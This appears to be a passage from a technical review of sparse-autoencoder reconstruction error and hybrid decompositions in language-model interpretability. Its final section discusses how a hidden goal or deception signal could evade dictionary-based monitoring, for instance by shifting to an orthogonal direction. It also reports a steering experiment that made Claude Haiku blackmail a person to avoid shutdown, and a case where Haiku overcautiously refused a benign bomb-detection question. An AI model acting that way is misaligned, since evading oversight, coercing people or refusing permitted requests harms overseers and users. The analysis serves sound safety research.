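- **Using other layers' dictionaries:** Reconstructions of the components that feed into layer 20 predicted between 4% and 14% of the nonlinear error. The SAE's own output at layer 20 predicted half of it, but Engels and colleagues warn that this may be misleading, because the error is partly a function of that output.

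The differences in the SAE test are small. Both new SAEs missed more than half of the variance, so even the linear error is hard to describe sparsely. The tests support the view that missing features are more common in the linear error, but not that the nonlinear error is entirely different in kind.

Some of the linear error might still be dense structure confined to particular subspaces. Engels and colleagues suggest giving SAEs a small dense channel alongside the sparse latents, and this channel could absorb such error.

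### How firm the constant is

A curve with a floor can fit the data very well even if the error never stops falling. Suppose we replace the constant in Engels and colleagues' formula with a term that shrinks as slowly as the error on Gaussian noise:

$$\text{FVU}(n) = 0.252\left(\frac{n}{16{,}384}\right)^{-0.04} + 0.059\left(\frac{n}{16{,}384}\right)^{-0.56}$$

At each doubling from 16,384 latents to about a million, this formula agrees with the original to within about 0.001. But for a trillion latents, it gives an error of 0.12, while the original gives 0.19. The data therefore can't show whether the error stops falling or just falls very slowly. The difference may not matter much in practice, since no one is likely to train a dictionary that large soon, but it matters a lot for any claim that part of the activity is irreducible.

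Training time is a more serious problem, because wider dictionaries need more training and both sets of experiments fell short at the largest widths. Gao and colleagues estimate that the number of tokens needed for convergence grows roughly as $n^{0.65}$ for GPT-4, and they lacked the computing power to train their 16-million-latent SAE that far. According to Zaher and colleagues, the widest Gemma Scope dictionaries are also the furthest from convergence. At a few combinations of width and sparsity, error rose when the dictionary got wider. Structure in the activations can't explain that, since a wider dictionary could contain the narrower one, with its extra latents inactive. Undertraining at the largest widths flattens the curve and makes the fitted floor too high.

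The fitted floor and the fitted rate of improvement also depend on each other. At three layers of Gemma 2 2B, Zaher and colleagues estimated that as width increased, error fell with an exponent of 0.38 to 0.40 when they included a floor in the fit, and 0.12 to 0.23 when they did not. Whether a slow decline is evidence of density therefore depends partly on whether the fit included a floor.

Finally, an SAE can have the right latents in its dictionary but activate the wrong ones, because its simple encoder is less powerful than the input-by-input search that Shi and colleagues describe. Engels and colleagues kept the Gemma Scope dictionaries but replaced the encoder with such a search, gradient pursuit, at the same L0. Total FVU fell by 3–5%, while the nonlinear error hardly changed.

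A better encoder therefore removes some error but not the supposed floor. This test is limited because gradient pursuit adds latents greedily and can miss the best combination. The dictionaries were also trained with the simple encoder, so their directions may suit that encoder. Training a dictionary and a stronger encoder together would be a better test.

The most direct way to check the whole method would be to add a dense component of known size to real activations, train dictionaries of several widths to convergence, and see whether the fitted floor rose by the expected amount. If the fit gave a similar floor on data with no dense structure, the constants for GPT-4 and Gemma would be weak evidence about density.

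### Measuring how much is missing

Variance is only one way to measure reconstruction error. Three common metrics measure different things, so their results can't be used interchangeably.

The FVU measures error at only one place in the model, while a circuit graph's replacement score covers whole paths through it. In *Cross-Layer TopK*, the replacement score was 0.62, so 38% of the weighted paths touched at least one error node, even though completeness at single nodes was 0.90. Small errors at each step can compound into a large error over the whole path. The two scores are consistent with this if a typical path has four or five steps, since $0.9^{4.5} \approx 0.62$.

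Researchers can also count the prompts for which they find a satisfactory explanation, but this count depends on human judgement and on the choice of prompts. A graph may show the main steps even if much of its influence passes through error nodes, and a graph with few errors may still be too large or too poorly labelled to understand.

Prediction loss reflects the model's behavior more directly, but how good a reconstruction looks still depends heavily on the scale. Gao and colleagues replaced the residual stream at one layer of GPT-4 with the output of their 16-million-latent SAE. On a scale where zeroing the stream counts as 0% and the unaltered model as 100%, the SAE preserved 98.2% of performance. Zeroing the stream damages the model so badly that even a poor reconstruction would score well on this scale. In terms of training compute, the altered GPT-4 predicted text only as well as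 a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute.

### Putting the error back

The loss shows that the residue as a whole matters for predictions. To see which part matters, Engels and colleagues ran Gemma 2 9B with the SAE's reconstruction at layer 20, then added back either the linear or the nonlinear part of the error. Each part reduced the extra prediction loss roughly in proportion to its size, though the linear part may have helped slightly more.

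The nonlinear error therefore can't be harmless noise with no effect on later layers. But the experiment gives no evidence that this error contains especially important computation. It also measures only average loss on ordinary text, so a rare behaviour could depend almost entirely on the error without affecting that average.

According to Engels and colleagues, Wes Gurnee found in 2024 that replacing activations with SAE reconstructions raised the loss more than random changes of the same length did, which suggested that SAE errors were unusually damaging. Later researchers instead compared SAE errors with changes in the direction of the difference between two real activations, and the errors no longer seemed unusually damaging. Random directions were probably a poor baseline because, in a space with thousands of dimensions, they mostly miss the directions the model uses.

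### When a few percent of the variance has most of the effect

A part of the activations can matter far more or far less than its variance suggests. Braun and colleagues studied a dictionary for GPT-2 Small in which hundreds of latents helped represent a direction that hardly affected predictions on most tokens. Anthropic's *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) describes a part of the activations that accounted for little of the variance but most of the effect that the researchers tested.

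The paper introduces the Jacobian lens, which finds a direction for each token in the vocabulary. For a given layer, the researchers calculated how a small change in the residual stream would affect the model's final vectors at the current and later positions, and averaged this over 1,000 texts. They then combined the result with the unembedding matrix to find the direction that most raises each token's logit on average. They call the set of vectors that can be built from a few of these directions the J-space. The J-space resembles the word-based dictionary in which Dawlah and colleagues found concepts but mostly not their roles.

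The test used Claude Sonnet 4.5 and had four steps:

1. The researchers recorded the residual stream just before the model answered "Tell me about" a concept, and subtracted the average for 100 other concepts. The result was a vector for that concept.
2. They approximated this vector with a combination of 16 lens directions. This part contained a median of only 6–7% of the vector's variance, and the remainder contained about 93%.
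3. They asked the model to think of an item from a category, such as a sport, and then name it. Before it answered, they swapped the item it had chosen for another, using only one of the two parts.
4. They counted how often the new item was among the model's five most likely answers.

| Vector used for the swap | New item in the top five |
|---|---|
| Lens direction for the item's name | 88% |
| The 6–7% part of the concept vector | 59% |
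| The remaining 93% | 5% |

The remainder's small effect also seemed to pass through the J-space. When the researchers held the relevant lens coordinates at their original values throughout the model, the remainder's success rate fell to zero. They found similar results when they inserted a concept into the activations and asked the model whether it noticed an unusual thought.

These numbers overstate the small part's effect at its natural size, because the researchers rescaled every change to the same length. A part with 6.5% of the variance is normally about a quarter as long as the full vector, so the rescaling made it almost four times larger relative to the remainder. The experiment therefore compares the directions' effects per unit of length, and doesn't show that the small part normally contributes more than ten times as much.

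The test also favours the J-space, because it measures the words the model outputs, and the method selects directions that make the model output particular words. With the J-space suppressed, the remaining 93% was enough for the model to write fluently and parse its input, but the model struggled with more complex reasoning.

Neel Nanda's contribution to a set of invited commentaries from Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues includes an independent replication of some of the wider findings on an open-weight model. But the Jacobian lens may not work well in small models. *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* compared it with the older logit lens, which applies the unembedding matrix directly to earlier layers. The Jacobian lens did worse at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 Small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 Medium.

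An SAE could have latents for much of the 93% in this experiment, so that share is not the SAE's reconstruction error. Researchers could run the same comparison on an SAE by splitting a concept vector into the part the dictionary reconstructs and the part it misses, swapping each at its natural length, and measuring several of the model's behaviours as well as its verbal output. A dictionary with an FVU of 0.05 could still fail this test if the missing 5% of variance included the directions a behaviour depends on.

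## Decompositions that combine sparse and dense parts

An ordinary SAE describes always-present signals with the same kind of latent it uses for rare ones. A hybrid decomposition gives the always-present signals a term of their own:

$$x = \underbrace{Dz}_{\text{sparse}} + \underbrace{\ell}_{\text{dense}} + \underbrace{e}_{\text{residue}}$$

Here $D$ is the dictionary, $z$ has only a few nonzero entries, and $\ell$ is a vector that can be nonzero on every token. Methods differ mainly in how they restrict $\ell$, which may have to lie in a small subspace, be a linear function of another layer's activations, or be computed from earlier tokens. Methods that imitate an MLP use the same form, with the MLP's output on the left.

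### Robust principal component analysis

The idea is older than language models. In video from a fixed camera, each frame is a still background plus a few moving objects. If the frames are the columns of a matrix $M$, the background has low rank because its columns are nearly identical, and the objects are sparse because they cover few pixels. Candès, Li and colleagues (2009), in *Robust Principal Component Analysis?*, proved that one can often recover both parts exactly by solving

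$$\min_{L,\,S}\; \|L\|_* + \lambda \|S\|_1 \quad \text{subject to} \quad L + S = M$$

The nuclear norm $\|L\|_*$ is the sum of the singular values of $L$. It is a proxy for rank, just as the L1 norm is a proxy for the number of nonzero entries.

The proof requires that the low-rank part not be sparse and that the sparse part not have low rank. A matrix with a single nonzero entry is both sparse and low-rank, so the data can't determine which part it belongs to. Candès and colleagues therefore require the singular vectors of $L$ to be spread over many coordinates and assume the nonzero entries of $S$ are in random positions. For an $n \times n$ matrix, the method then works with high probability when the rank of $L$ is at most of order $n/(\log n)^2$, even if a fixed fraction of the entries in $S$ are nonzero.

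The sparse part of a hybrid SAE combines a few dictionary directions, rather than having a few nonzero coordinates. Mardani, Mateos and Giannakis (2012) studied this kind of decomposition in *Recovery of Low-Rank Plus Compressed Sparse Matrices*, to find anomalies in network traffic. They wrote the data as $Y = X + RA$, with a low-rank $X$, a known dictionary $R$ and a sparse $A$. The split is unique only if no combination of the active dictionary directions also fits inside the low-rank structure. Suppose $X$ spans 20 directions and the dictionary's direction for "Paris" lies in that span. Moving the Paris component from $RA$ to $X$ leaves the rank at 20 and makes $A$ sparser, so the wrong split would score better.

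These guarantees don't carry over to language models, because an SAE learns its dictionary together with the rest of the decomposition. The dictionary also has tens of thousands of directions in a few thousand dimensions, so many latents will lie partly inside any subspace of reasonable size.

### What a dense term can absorb

The main danger is a dense term so flexible that it lowers the error without explaining anything. If the dense term $\ell$ can be any linear function of $x$, it can equal $x$, which makes the error zero.

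Limiting the dense term's rank reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Suppose 4,096-dimensional activations contain only sparse features, whose directions are spread evenly. A dense term that keeps any 410 dimensions reproduces, on average, a tenth of each feature's squared length. If the dictionary alone misses 20% of the variance, evenly spread, adding the dense term lowers that to 18%, even though the activations have no dense structure. The dense term would contain fragments of thousands of features and look like noise when inspected.

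A low-rank term also can't hold most of the variation in the residual stream. *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* (2025) measured effective rank, the number of directions over which the variance is spread, at the middle layer of Llama 3.1 8B. The effective rank was about 90% of the available dimensions for the residual stream and for MLP outputs, and about 60% for attention outputs. The measurement excluded rare vectors with extremely large norms, which would have made the effective rank much lower.

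### Skip transcoders

A skip transcoder adds a linear bypass to an ordinary transcoder. Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, predict an MLP's output from its input $x$ as

$$f(x) = W_2\,\text{TopK}(W_1 x + b_1) + W_{\text{skip}}\,x + b_2$$

The bypass addresses a limit on rank. With $k$ active latents, a transcoder's output can move in at most $k$ directions in response to a small change in its input, while a real MLP's output can move in many more. The matrix $W_{\text{skip}}$ adds a linear response in all directions. It starts at zero, and training changes it only as far as that reduces the error.

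The table shows how much the model's prediction loss rises when each method's output replaces the MLP's. The SAEs here reconstruct MLP outputs, and a dash means there is no result.

| Model | Active latents | SAE | Transcoder | Skip transcoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | 32 | 1.10% | 1.23% | 0.73% |
| Pythia 160M | 64 | 0.79% | 1.46% | 0.59% |
| Pythia 410M | 32 | 0.49% | – | 0.43% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 32 | 1.50% | – | 1.00% |
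| Gemma 2 2B | 32 | 1.60% | – | 0.53% |

With 32 active latents, the bypass removed about 40% of the plain transcoder's damage. The gap is larger with 64 active latents, but the plain transcoder got worse there despite having more latents, which suggests a poor training run. In the three larger models, the transcoder with a bypass is compared only with SAEs, so the results don't separate the effect of the bypass from the effect of using a transcoder.

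Paulo and colleagues conclude that the bypass does not reduce interpretability. In one test on Pythia 160M, a language model used explanations of the latents to judge where they fire, and was right 86.4% of the time for skip transcoders, 85.4% for plain ones and 74.6% for SAEs. These scores cover only the sparse latents and leave out $W_{\text{skip}}$, which has 5.3 million entries in Gemma 2 2B. Paulo and colleagues left analysing this matrix to future work and suggested starting with its singular value decomposition. *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* (2025) later favoured skip transcoders because the bypass repairs their reconstruction error, but it also scored only the sparse latents.

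The bypass should be easier to study than an arbitrary residue, because it applies the same linear map to every input. If an earlier latent $i$ writes along $D_i$ and a later latent $j$ reads along $u_j$, the contribution through the bypass is

$$z_i\,\langle u_j,\, W_{\text{skip}} D_i \rangle$$

and only $z_i$ depends on the text. A circuit graph could therefore include these connections. However, $W_{\text{skip}}$ reads the whole of $x$, including whatever the earlier dictionary missed, and carries that past the sparse latents as well. A graph that didn't show this part as an error node would look more complete than it is.

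The bypass also doesn't seem to replace dense latents. Paulo and colleagues found no significant difference in firing rates between SAEs and skip transcoders.

### Subtracting what an earlier layer predicts

Because layers only add to the residual stream, much of what an SAE finds at one layer was already there several layers before. Poduval, Yeung and colleagues (2026), in *ReSAE*, remove this part before training. For two chosen layers with activations $h_1$ and $h_2$, the method has three steps:

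1. Fit a matrix $A$ and an offset $c$ so that $A h_1 + c$ predicts $h_2$ as well as possible.
2. Train an SAE on the remainder, $r = h_2 - (A h_1 + c)$.
3. Rebuild the later activation from the earlier reconstruction, as $\hat h_2 = A \hat h_1 + c + \hat r$.

The third step makes this dense term safer than a skip transcoder's. It reads $\hat h_1$, which a sparse dictionary has already rebuilt, and not the raw activation. If $\hat h_1 = D_1 z_1 + \mu$, then apart from a constant,

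$$\hat h_2 = (A D_1)\, z_1 + D_2\, z_2$$

so the later activation is still a sum of a limited number of latents, some of them with directions moved by $A$. Nothing can get through that a latent didn't encode.

Poduval and colleagues compared this with ordinary SAEs at four layers of Pythia 1.4B, with 40 to 320 active latents per layer. The new dictionaries explained 78–86% of the variance, compared with 82–90% for ordinary SAEs. But the model predicted text better with the new dictionaries at every sparsity level when the reconstructions replaced the activations at all four layers. In this test, each SAE took its input from a run without replacements. With 320 active latents per layer, the model's loss was 2.40 using the new dictionaries, compared with 2.26 for the intact model.

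In a second version, each SAE read activations that the earlier replacements had disturbed. The new dictionaries then did worse than ordinary SAEs with few active latents and better with 160 or more. In Gemma 2 9B, with 160 latents and four to seven layers replaced, the new dictionaries raised the loss by 0.74 to 1.09, while ordinary SAEs raised it by 1.59 to 2.37. Even the smaller increases double or triple perplexity.

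Poduval and colleagues think the method moves the dictionary's capacity from information that is just passing through to information that later layers use. The comparison with ordinary SAEs isn't quite even, because at the fourth layer the new reconstruction draws on latents from all four dictionaries, up to four times as many as an ordinary SAE has there. The total across the four layers is the same.

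The new latents were better than ordinary SAE latents for predicting properties such as a text's topic. With 40 active latents in Pythia, classifiers using five of the new latents reached 87.9% accuracy, compared with 84.9% for ordinary SAEs. The new latents were usually worse for removing a misleading cue without damaging the useful signal.

Nobody has interpreted the matrices $A$, which the method stores at full rank. Poduval and colleagues also warn that a stronger predictor could remove structure that people would want to see. The dense latents in Gemma 2 2B span much the same subspace from layer 10 to layer 22, so a linear map between two of those layers should carry most of that subspace forward. If it does, the later dictionaries should contain few dense latents, and counting them would show whether $A$ holds the model's dense variables.

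### Linear maps that switch on and off

A skip transcoder applies one linear map to every input. In 2025, Lindsey, Chen and colleagues, in *Sparse mixtures of linear transforms*, described a method (MOLT) that learns many such maps and uses a few at a time:

$$f(x) = \sum_t \phi(e_t \cdot x - b_t)\; U_t V_t\, x$$

The factor $\phi(e_t \cdot x - b_t)$ determines whether transform $t$ is active and how strongly. The product $U_t V_t$ is a matrix of limited rank that acts on the whole input.

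One motive was arithmetic, where Anthropic's transcoders had represented addition as a table of special cases, such as "ends in 6 plus ends in 9". If the model represents the last digit as an angle on a circle, adding a number that ends in 9 always rotates it by 324°, which is a linear map of rank 2. Ten transforms, one for each last digit of the second number, could replace 100 entries in the table.

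Lindsey and colleagues trained MOLTs and transcoders with equal numbers of parameters on the middle layer of Claude 3.5 Haiku. At the same L0, MOLTs had much lower error. The smallest MOLTs did better than transcoders trained with 1,024 times as much compute, and the largest of these transcoders had about 10 million latents. The transcoders' error seemed to level off as they grew, while the MOLTs' error did not, though the researchers say that poor tuning might explain the levelling off. If the levelling off is real, part of a transcoder's minimum error comes from its architecture rather than from anything irreducible in the MLP.

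Comparing at equal L0 favors MOLTs. Their transforms have ranks from 32 to 512, with an average of about 83, so ten active transforms can write in roughly 830 directions, while ten transcoder latents can write in ten. A second test is less open to this objection. In an 18-layer model, Lindsey and colleagues measured how the MLP's output responds to small changes in its input. A method that imitates the outputs without imitating the computation should fail this test. MOLTs matched the real MLP's response much better than transcoders did, and the transcoders' match got worse as they grew.

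*Secret mixtures of experts inside your LLM* (2025) trained small networks to imitate the middle MLP layer of Pythia 410M and other models. A mixture of experts, which uses only a few of its subnetworks on each input, approximated these layers well with far fewer active parameters than the originals.

The conditions that activate the transforms are about as clear as those of transcoder latents. Higher-rank transforms fire more often, and they include one for full stops and one for Spanish text. It is harder to say what a transform does to its input. Lindsey and colleagues first listed the pairs of SAE latents that each transform connects most strongly, but couldn't make sense of the lists. They had more success labelling the connections in circuit graphs with the transforms that carried them. Some transforms then had a recognisable function, but many connections ran through transforms for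 common words such as "is". In one case, a "France" transform connected a "France" latent to a "Paris" latent, which adds nothing to the explanation.

The transforms could also help explain the error an SAE leaves. Lindsey and colleagues point out that one can rewrite this error as a sum over pairs, each consisting of an earlier latent and a transform. A concept too rare to have its own latent might appear in that sum as a common latent combined with a common transform. They had not yet tried this.

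### A dense part from context

*Priors in Time* gives the dense part to context. Its method, Temporal Feature Analysis, splits the activation at token $t$ into a part that earlier tokens predict and a part that is new:

$$x_t = D\,(p_t + n_t) + e_t$$

Both parts use the same dictionary. The new part $n_t$ is sparse, and the predictable part $p_t$ is a weighted average of non-sparse codes for earlier tokens. The current activation sets the weights, so $p_t$ isn't purely a forecast from earlier tokens.

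On web text, the method explained 79% of the variance in Gemma 2 2B's activations, the same as the best ordinary SAE in the comparison. The dense part made up about 80% of the reconstruction's length but explained only 17% of the variance by itself, while the sparse part explained 66%. A signal that hardly changes from token to token would produce this pattern, because it adds length but little variance. A dense part trained alone explained 40%, so context can predict more of the variance than the 17% attributed to it in the combined version. The split between dense and sparse therefore depends partly on how the two parts compete during training.

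This dense part has been inspected more closely than that of any other hybrid so far. In 50 synthetic stories with clear event boundaries, two tokens had much more similar dense codes if they came from the same event. In sentences such as "The old man the boat", where "man" is a verb, the dense codes grouped the words according to the correct reading, while ordinary SAE codes followed the misleading one. On a scale from 0 to 1, the dense part had a similarity of 0.75 to the slowly changing half of the activations and 0.18 to the fast-changing half. For ordinary SAEs, the similarities were about 0.36 and 0.54. These tests of what the dense part tracks don't establish how the model uses it.

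The dense part could still absorb sparse features. It can't take over a feature the first time the feature appears, but in a text that keeps mentioning Paris, it could absorb a sparse "Paris" feature after the first mention, once the feature is predictable. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* found that adding the latents active one token earlier to an SAE's reconstruction reduced the error, and that in one example most latents helped along their own directions. Some of the context signal may therefore be ordinary sparse features that fade slowly.

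A decomposition may not need a dense term to separate slow from fast information. *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) divides a sparse dictionary into high-level latents and low-level latents, which reconstruct what the high-level ones leave out. The high-level latents grouped tokens by topic and by source text. The low-level latents recovered syntax, although they were not trained to do so.

### Reserving a fixed subspace

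The simplest hybrid would set aside $r$ directions that are always on and train a sparse dictionary on the rest:

$$x = Px + Dz + e$$

where $P$ projects onto the reserved directions. Delisle and Tan's remedy for massive activations, which sets aside only the direction of greatest variance, is the case $r = 1$. The content of this dense part is fairly well understood, since it mostly encodes the attention sink, but most of the error outside that direction remained.

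Sun and colleagues built the sparse part of a decomposition with larger $r$ when they removed the subspace of the dense latents and trained a new SAE on what was left. Adding the subspace back would give a hybrid whose dense part contains position, word class, confidence and the other signals in their taxonomy. This hybrid could free the slots that antipodal pairs take up in an ordinary SAE, but no published work seems to compare the two.

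So far, adding a dense term to a description of activations has lowered the error only a little or not at all, but adding linear maps to a description of an MLP's computation has lowered it a lot. This makes sense if there are only a few known dense variables and SAEs already reconstruct them well, while a transcoder's main limitation is the low rank of its response.

### Splitting the weights

Parameter decomposition avoids the choice between sparse and dense activations by splitting the model's weights. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) introduced the version that current work builds on, and *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) adapted it to transformers. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, applied a stronger form to a whole small language model. They write each weight matrix as

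$$W = \sum_c U_c V_c^{\top} + \Delta$$

Each subcomponent reads along one direction, $V_c$, and writes along another, $U_c$, and $\Delta$ is what the subcomponents leave over. A second network estimates how important each subcomponent is on each token, from 0 to 1. Training pushes these estimates down and requires the model's output to stay the same when the unimportant parts are scaled down by any amount, including the combination of amounts that changes the output most.

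A subcomponent can read a dense signal and still be needed only rarely. For example, the model represents the current position in the sentence on every token, but a weight that uses this to predict a full stop may matter only near the end of a sentence.

The model had four layers and 67 million parameters. The decomposition used 9,972 subcomponents, of which an average of 205 (2.1%) mattered on any one token. The table shows how well the model predicted text with different parts removed. The last column gives the share of the original training computation needed to train an equally good model.

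| Parts of the weights in use | Loss | Equivalent training |
|---|---|---|
| All | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents, without $\Delta$ | 2.72 | 82% |
| As above, unimportant ones turned down at random | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only subcomponents with nonzero importance | 2.94 | 12% |

The unexplained $\Delta$ therefore matters little, and most of the loss comes from using only a few subcomponents at a time. The output is also not fully robust. A search for the most damaging combination changed the predictions moderately after 20 steps and destroyed them after 160. However, Bushnaq and colleagues argue that a good decomposition needn't withstand every such attack.

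Replacing all four MLPs at once with this method did less damage than replacing them with transcoders, for the same number of active parts or active parameters. The advantage disappeared when both methods had the same training objective, although the transcoders then did well mainly on that objective.

Most subcomponents matter on recognisable kinds of text. But in some runs, a single subcomponent took part in two unrelated computations, one when its input was strongly positive and the other when it was strongly negative. Bushnaq and colleagues added a penalty on frequent use to split such subcomponents. This merging is the reverse of the problem with antipodal pairs, where an SAE splits one signed quantity into two latents.

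### How to report a hybrid

A lower error means little for a hybrid unless readers also know how much the dense part did. Three numbers would make results comparable:

- **Rank.** A dense term of rank $r$ can use $r$ directions on every token. A hybrid with 32 active latents and a rank-25 term should therefore compete with an SAE that has 57 active latents. This is a strict standard, since a fixed direction takes less explaining than a latent picked from thousands.
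- **Variance.** A term that keeps $r$ of $d$ dimensions takes a share $r/d$ of the variance even when the activations have no dense structure. Only the excess over this baseline can count as evidence, and even that may come from common sparse features. Training the same hybrid on artificial data made only of sparse features would give a better baseline.
- **Behaviour.** Researchers should replace the dense part with its average, measure how much worse the model predicts, and then do the same for the sparse part. If losing the sparse part hardly matters, its readable latents explain little of what the model does.

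The natural control for a bypass such as $W_{\text{skip}}$ is the best linear approximation of the MLP with no latents. Paulo and colleagues also suggest this comparison.

None of these numbers directly measures whether the dense part has absorbed sparse features. One could test this by training the same dictionary with and without the dense term and checking which latents disappear when it is added. The dense term is working as intended if only latents for position, word class and confidence disappear. If latents for landmarks or languages disappear too, the dense term has lowered the error but also removed part of the explanation.

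## Whether safety-relevant computation could sit in the unexplained part

Every decomposition so far, including the hybrids, leaves a residue that affects the model's behaviour. A dangerous mechanism, such as a hidden goal, could therefore be in that residue, where nobody can inspect it. How much this matters depends on what researchers want to claim about the model.

### Finding a mechanism and ruling one out

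A researcher can show that a model contains a harmful mechanism by finding one example, such as a group of latents that fire when the model deceives someone and whose ablation stops the deception, even if the rest of the model remains unexplained. Ruling out harmful mechanisms requires examining the whole model, including the part that remains unexplained.

Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, uses the term "enumerative safety" for the plan to make models safe through exhaustive and highly accurate interpretability. For this to work, a list of the model's parts must cover everything that affects behaviour, each label must be right, and parts that are harmless alone must not be harmful together. If anything left unexplained affects behaviour, the list is incomplete.

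A search that finds nothing is still evidence. Let $p$ be the probability, before the search, that the model has a harmful mechanism, and let $c$ be the chance that the search would find it if it existed. If the search never raises false alarms and finds nothing, the probability falls to

$$\frac{p\,(1-c)}{1 - p\,c}$$

Starting from 10%, a search with $c = 50\%$ lowers the probability to 5.3%, and one with $c = 99\%$ lowers it to 0.1%.

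The share of variance that a dictionary explains is a poor estimate of $c$. The FVU is an average over tokens, so it hardly changes if the dictionary completely misses a mechanism that is active on one token in a million. $c$ also differs between mechanisms, since a dictionary might reliably reveal flattery but miss sabotage. The most direct way to estimate $c$ is to plant mechanisms of a known kind in models and count how often auditors find them.

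A circuit graph can support a stronger claim about a single output, because its error nodes show how much of the influence on that output is unexplained. If almost none of the influence passes through them, a hidden cause could only be in what the graph holds fixed, such as the attention weights. But this claim does not extend to prompts that nobody has traced.

### How a signal could escape the dictionary

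The simplest possibility is that the dictionary misses safety-relevant features by accident. It may be too small, the signal may be too weak to justify the sparsity penalty, or the relevant texts may be too rare in the SAE's training data. Dictionaries miss harmless features for these reasons, so they are likely to miss harmful ones too.

A signal could also be dense because it is always relevant. For example, a persistent goal or a representation of being tested might influence every token the model writes. If such a signal is strong and varies in strength, an SAE should learn dense latents for it, as it does for position in the sentence. The signal therefore need not be in the unexplained part.

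A goal that never varied would be harder to notice. Suppose training adds the same vector $g$ to every activation at one layer. A new SAE can add $g$ to its decoder's fixed offset and adjust its encoder to compensate. Its latents, residue and FVU would be unchanged, so a researcher who inspected only those would miss $g$. Comparing the offsets of SAEs trained before and after the change could reveal $g$, but not what it does.

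How dense a signal is also depends on the text. A signal that the text is probably a test could be active throughout a safety evaluation and absent from nearly all web pages. A dictionary trained on web pages might then have no latent for it, even though the signal is dense in the texts where it matters most.

There is little evidence about persistent goals. None of the dense latents that Sun and colleagues classified in Gemma 2 2B encodes a persistent goal, but they classified fewer than half of the dense latents, and the model is small. There is better evidence that models can internally represent a situation as a likely test without mentioning this in their output, although that evidence comes from tools that don't use a sparse dictionary.

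Finally, training could move a signal to a direction that the dictionary misses. Suppose developers penalised a model whenever a "deception" latent fired. The model could avoid the penalty by no longer deceiving anyone, or by representing deception along a different direction. A latent with encoder direction $w$ responds to a signal of strength $s$ along direction $v$ in proportion to $s\,\langle w, v\rangle$, which is zero when the two directions are at right angles. Later layers could learn to read the new direction. A new SAE trained on the changed model might find the signal again.

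None of the experiments below trained a model against a dictionary, so they don't test this last possibility. One of them used a model that had learned to conceal its objective in its answers, but that doesn't require hiding anything in its activations.

### A refusal that leads back to error nodes

In April 2025, Anthropic published a case in which the unexplained part seemed to contain the cause of a safety behaviour. Claude 3.5 Haiku refuses direct requests for bomb-making instructions, and earlier graphs had attributed these refusals to latents for making a bomb. Haiku also refused a new prompt that gave the word as separate letters, "B O M B", and asked the model to put them together and explain how to make one.

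The graph showed a familiar path, in which the letters activated latents for bombs, these activated latents for harmful requests, and those made the model begin a refusal. But the researchers found no latents specific to making a bomb. One bomb latent promoted several of the harmful-request latents, but that latent alone couldn't explain the refusal, because it fired more strongly on "How do I detect a bomb?", which Haiku answers. When the researchers set this latent aside and traced the early harmful-request latents back further, they mostly reached error nodes.

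The graph was still useful. The word "make" had little influence in it, so replacing "make" with "detect" shouldn't have changed the response. Haiku did refuse the changed prompt, and its refusal wrongly implied that the user wanted to create explosives. It also refused the plain question "How do I detect a B O M B?" When the researchers disguised "bomb" as the initials of a phrase, Haiku answered the question about detection.

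The spaced letters therefore seem to trigger the refusal. The researchers speculated that the spacing resembles jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards) that Haiku had learned to refuse in training, but they found no latent for disguised text that would support this.

The missing cause could be an ordinary sparse feature that the dictionary lacked, since the graph contains no evidence that it is dense or irreducible. One could test this by training a dictionary on many prompts with disguised words and checking whether the error nodes lose influence. In this case the unexplained part made the model too cautious, but the cause of a harmful answer could also be in the unexplained part.

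#### Misleading labels

Latents in the dictionary can also be misinterpreted. In the same study, one latent seemed to be specifically about making bombs because its displayed examples came from too narrow a set of texts. When the researchers tried more varied text, the latent fired just as strongly on the username "bombayrocks" and nearly as strongly on bomb emojis.

In May 2026, Anthropic reported a related problem with latents for desperation in Claude Haiku 4.5. The researchers used a test in which an AI assistant learns that it will be shut down and has the means to blackmail the person responsible. Haiku normally recognises the test and refuses to take part. Steering towards one of the latents made it blackmail the person, while steering towards others with similar descriptions had no effect. The effective latent was connected to later latents about acting on desperation, while the others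 were connected to latents about discussing it.

They also collected ten groups of three to five similar-looking latents. In each group, suppressing only one of the latents changed the answer to a given prompt. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked the latents in each group by how likely they were to have this effect. On a scale where 0 is perfect and guessing would average 0.5, it scored 0.457 when given the texts that most activated each latent. Adding the tokens each latent promotes and its connections to later latents improved the score to 0.355.

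The researchers chose these groups because the latents looked alike, so typical latents should be easier to tell apart. Steering also shows only what a latent can cause when amplified, not that it causes blackmail in normal use. Even so, labels based on top examples aren't accurate enough for enumerative safety.

### Probes for harmful intent

In the 2025 report that introduced the penalty on frequent latents, Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind also tested SAEs on a practical safety task. They trained probes on layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B to detect prompts in which the user wants help with something harmful, whether or not the model refuses.

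The training set contained 4,046 prompts. The harmful ones came from HarmBench and the harmless ones from Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions. The researchers added jailbreaks to some harmful prompts. They made others harmless by adding an instruction, such as one asking only how many words the prompt contained. They tested the probes on 3,850 prompts from other sources, with jailbreaks and harmless instructions that hadn't appeared in training.

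A linear probe on the raw residual stream had an AUROC of 1.0 on familiar data and over 0.999 on new data. AUROC is the chance that a random harmful prompt gets a higher score than a random harmless one.

Probes that used five or more SAE latents were nearly perfect on familiar data but did worse on new data than the linear probe. The best single latent did even worse on new data, though it improved after the researchers fine-tuned the SAE on chats. The researchers had expected probes that used only a few latents to do better on new data, because such probes should be less likely to pick up accidental patterns.

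The researchers considered several explanations and guessed that more than one was true. Harmful intent may not be a basic concept in the model, in which case the linear probe succeeds by mixing many concepts. The model may have the concept, but the SAE may have failed to learn it. Or the latents may be good, but the sparse probe may have picked ones that track accidental features of the training data.

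The comparison was slightly unfair to SAEs. One of the SAE latents that best separated the two kinds of prompts seemed to detect question marks, which showed the researchers that only the harmless prompts contained questions. They removed such differences before the final tests. Without this help from the SAE, the linear probe might have learned those differences and done worse on new data.

#### What a perfect dictionary would achieve

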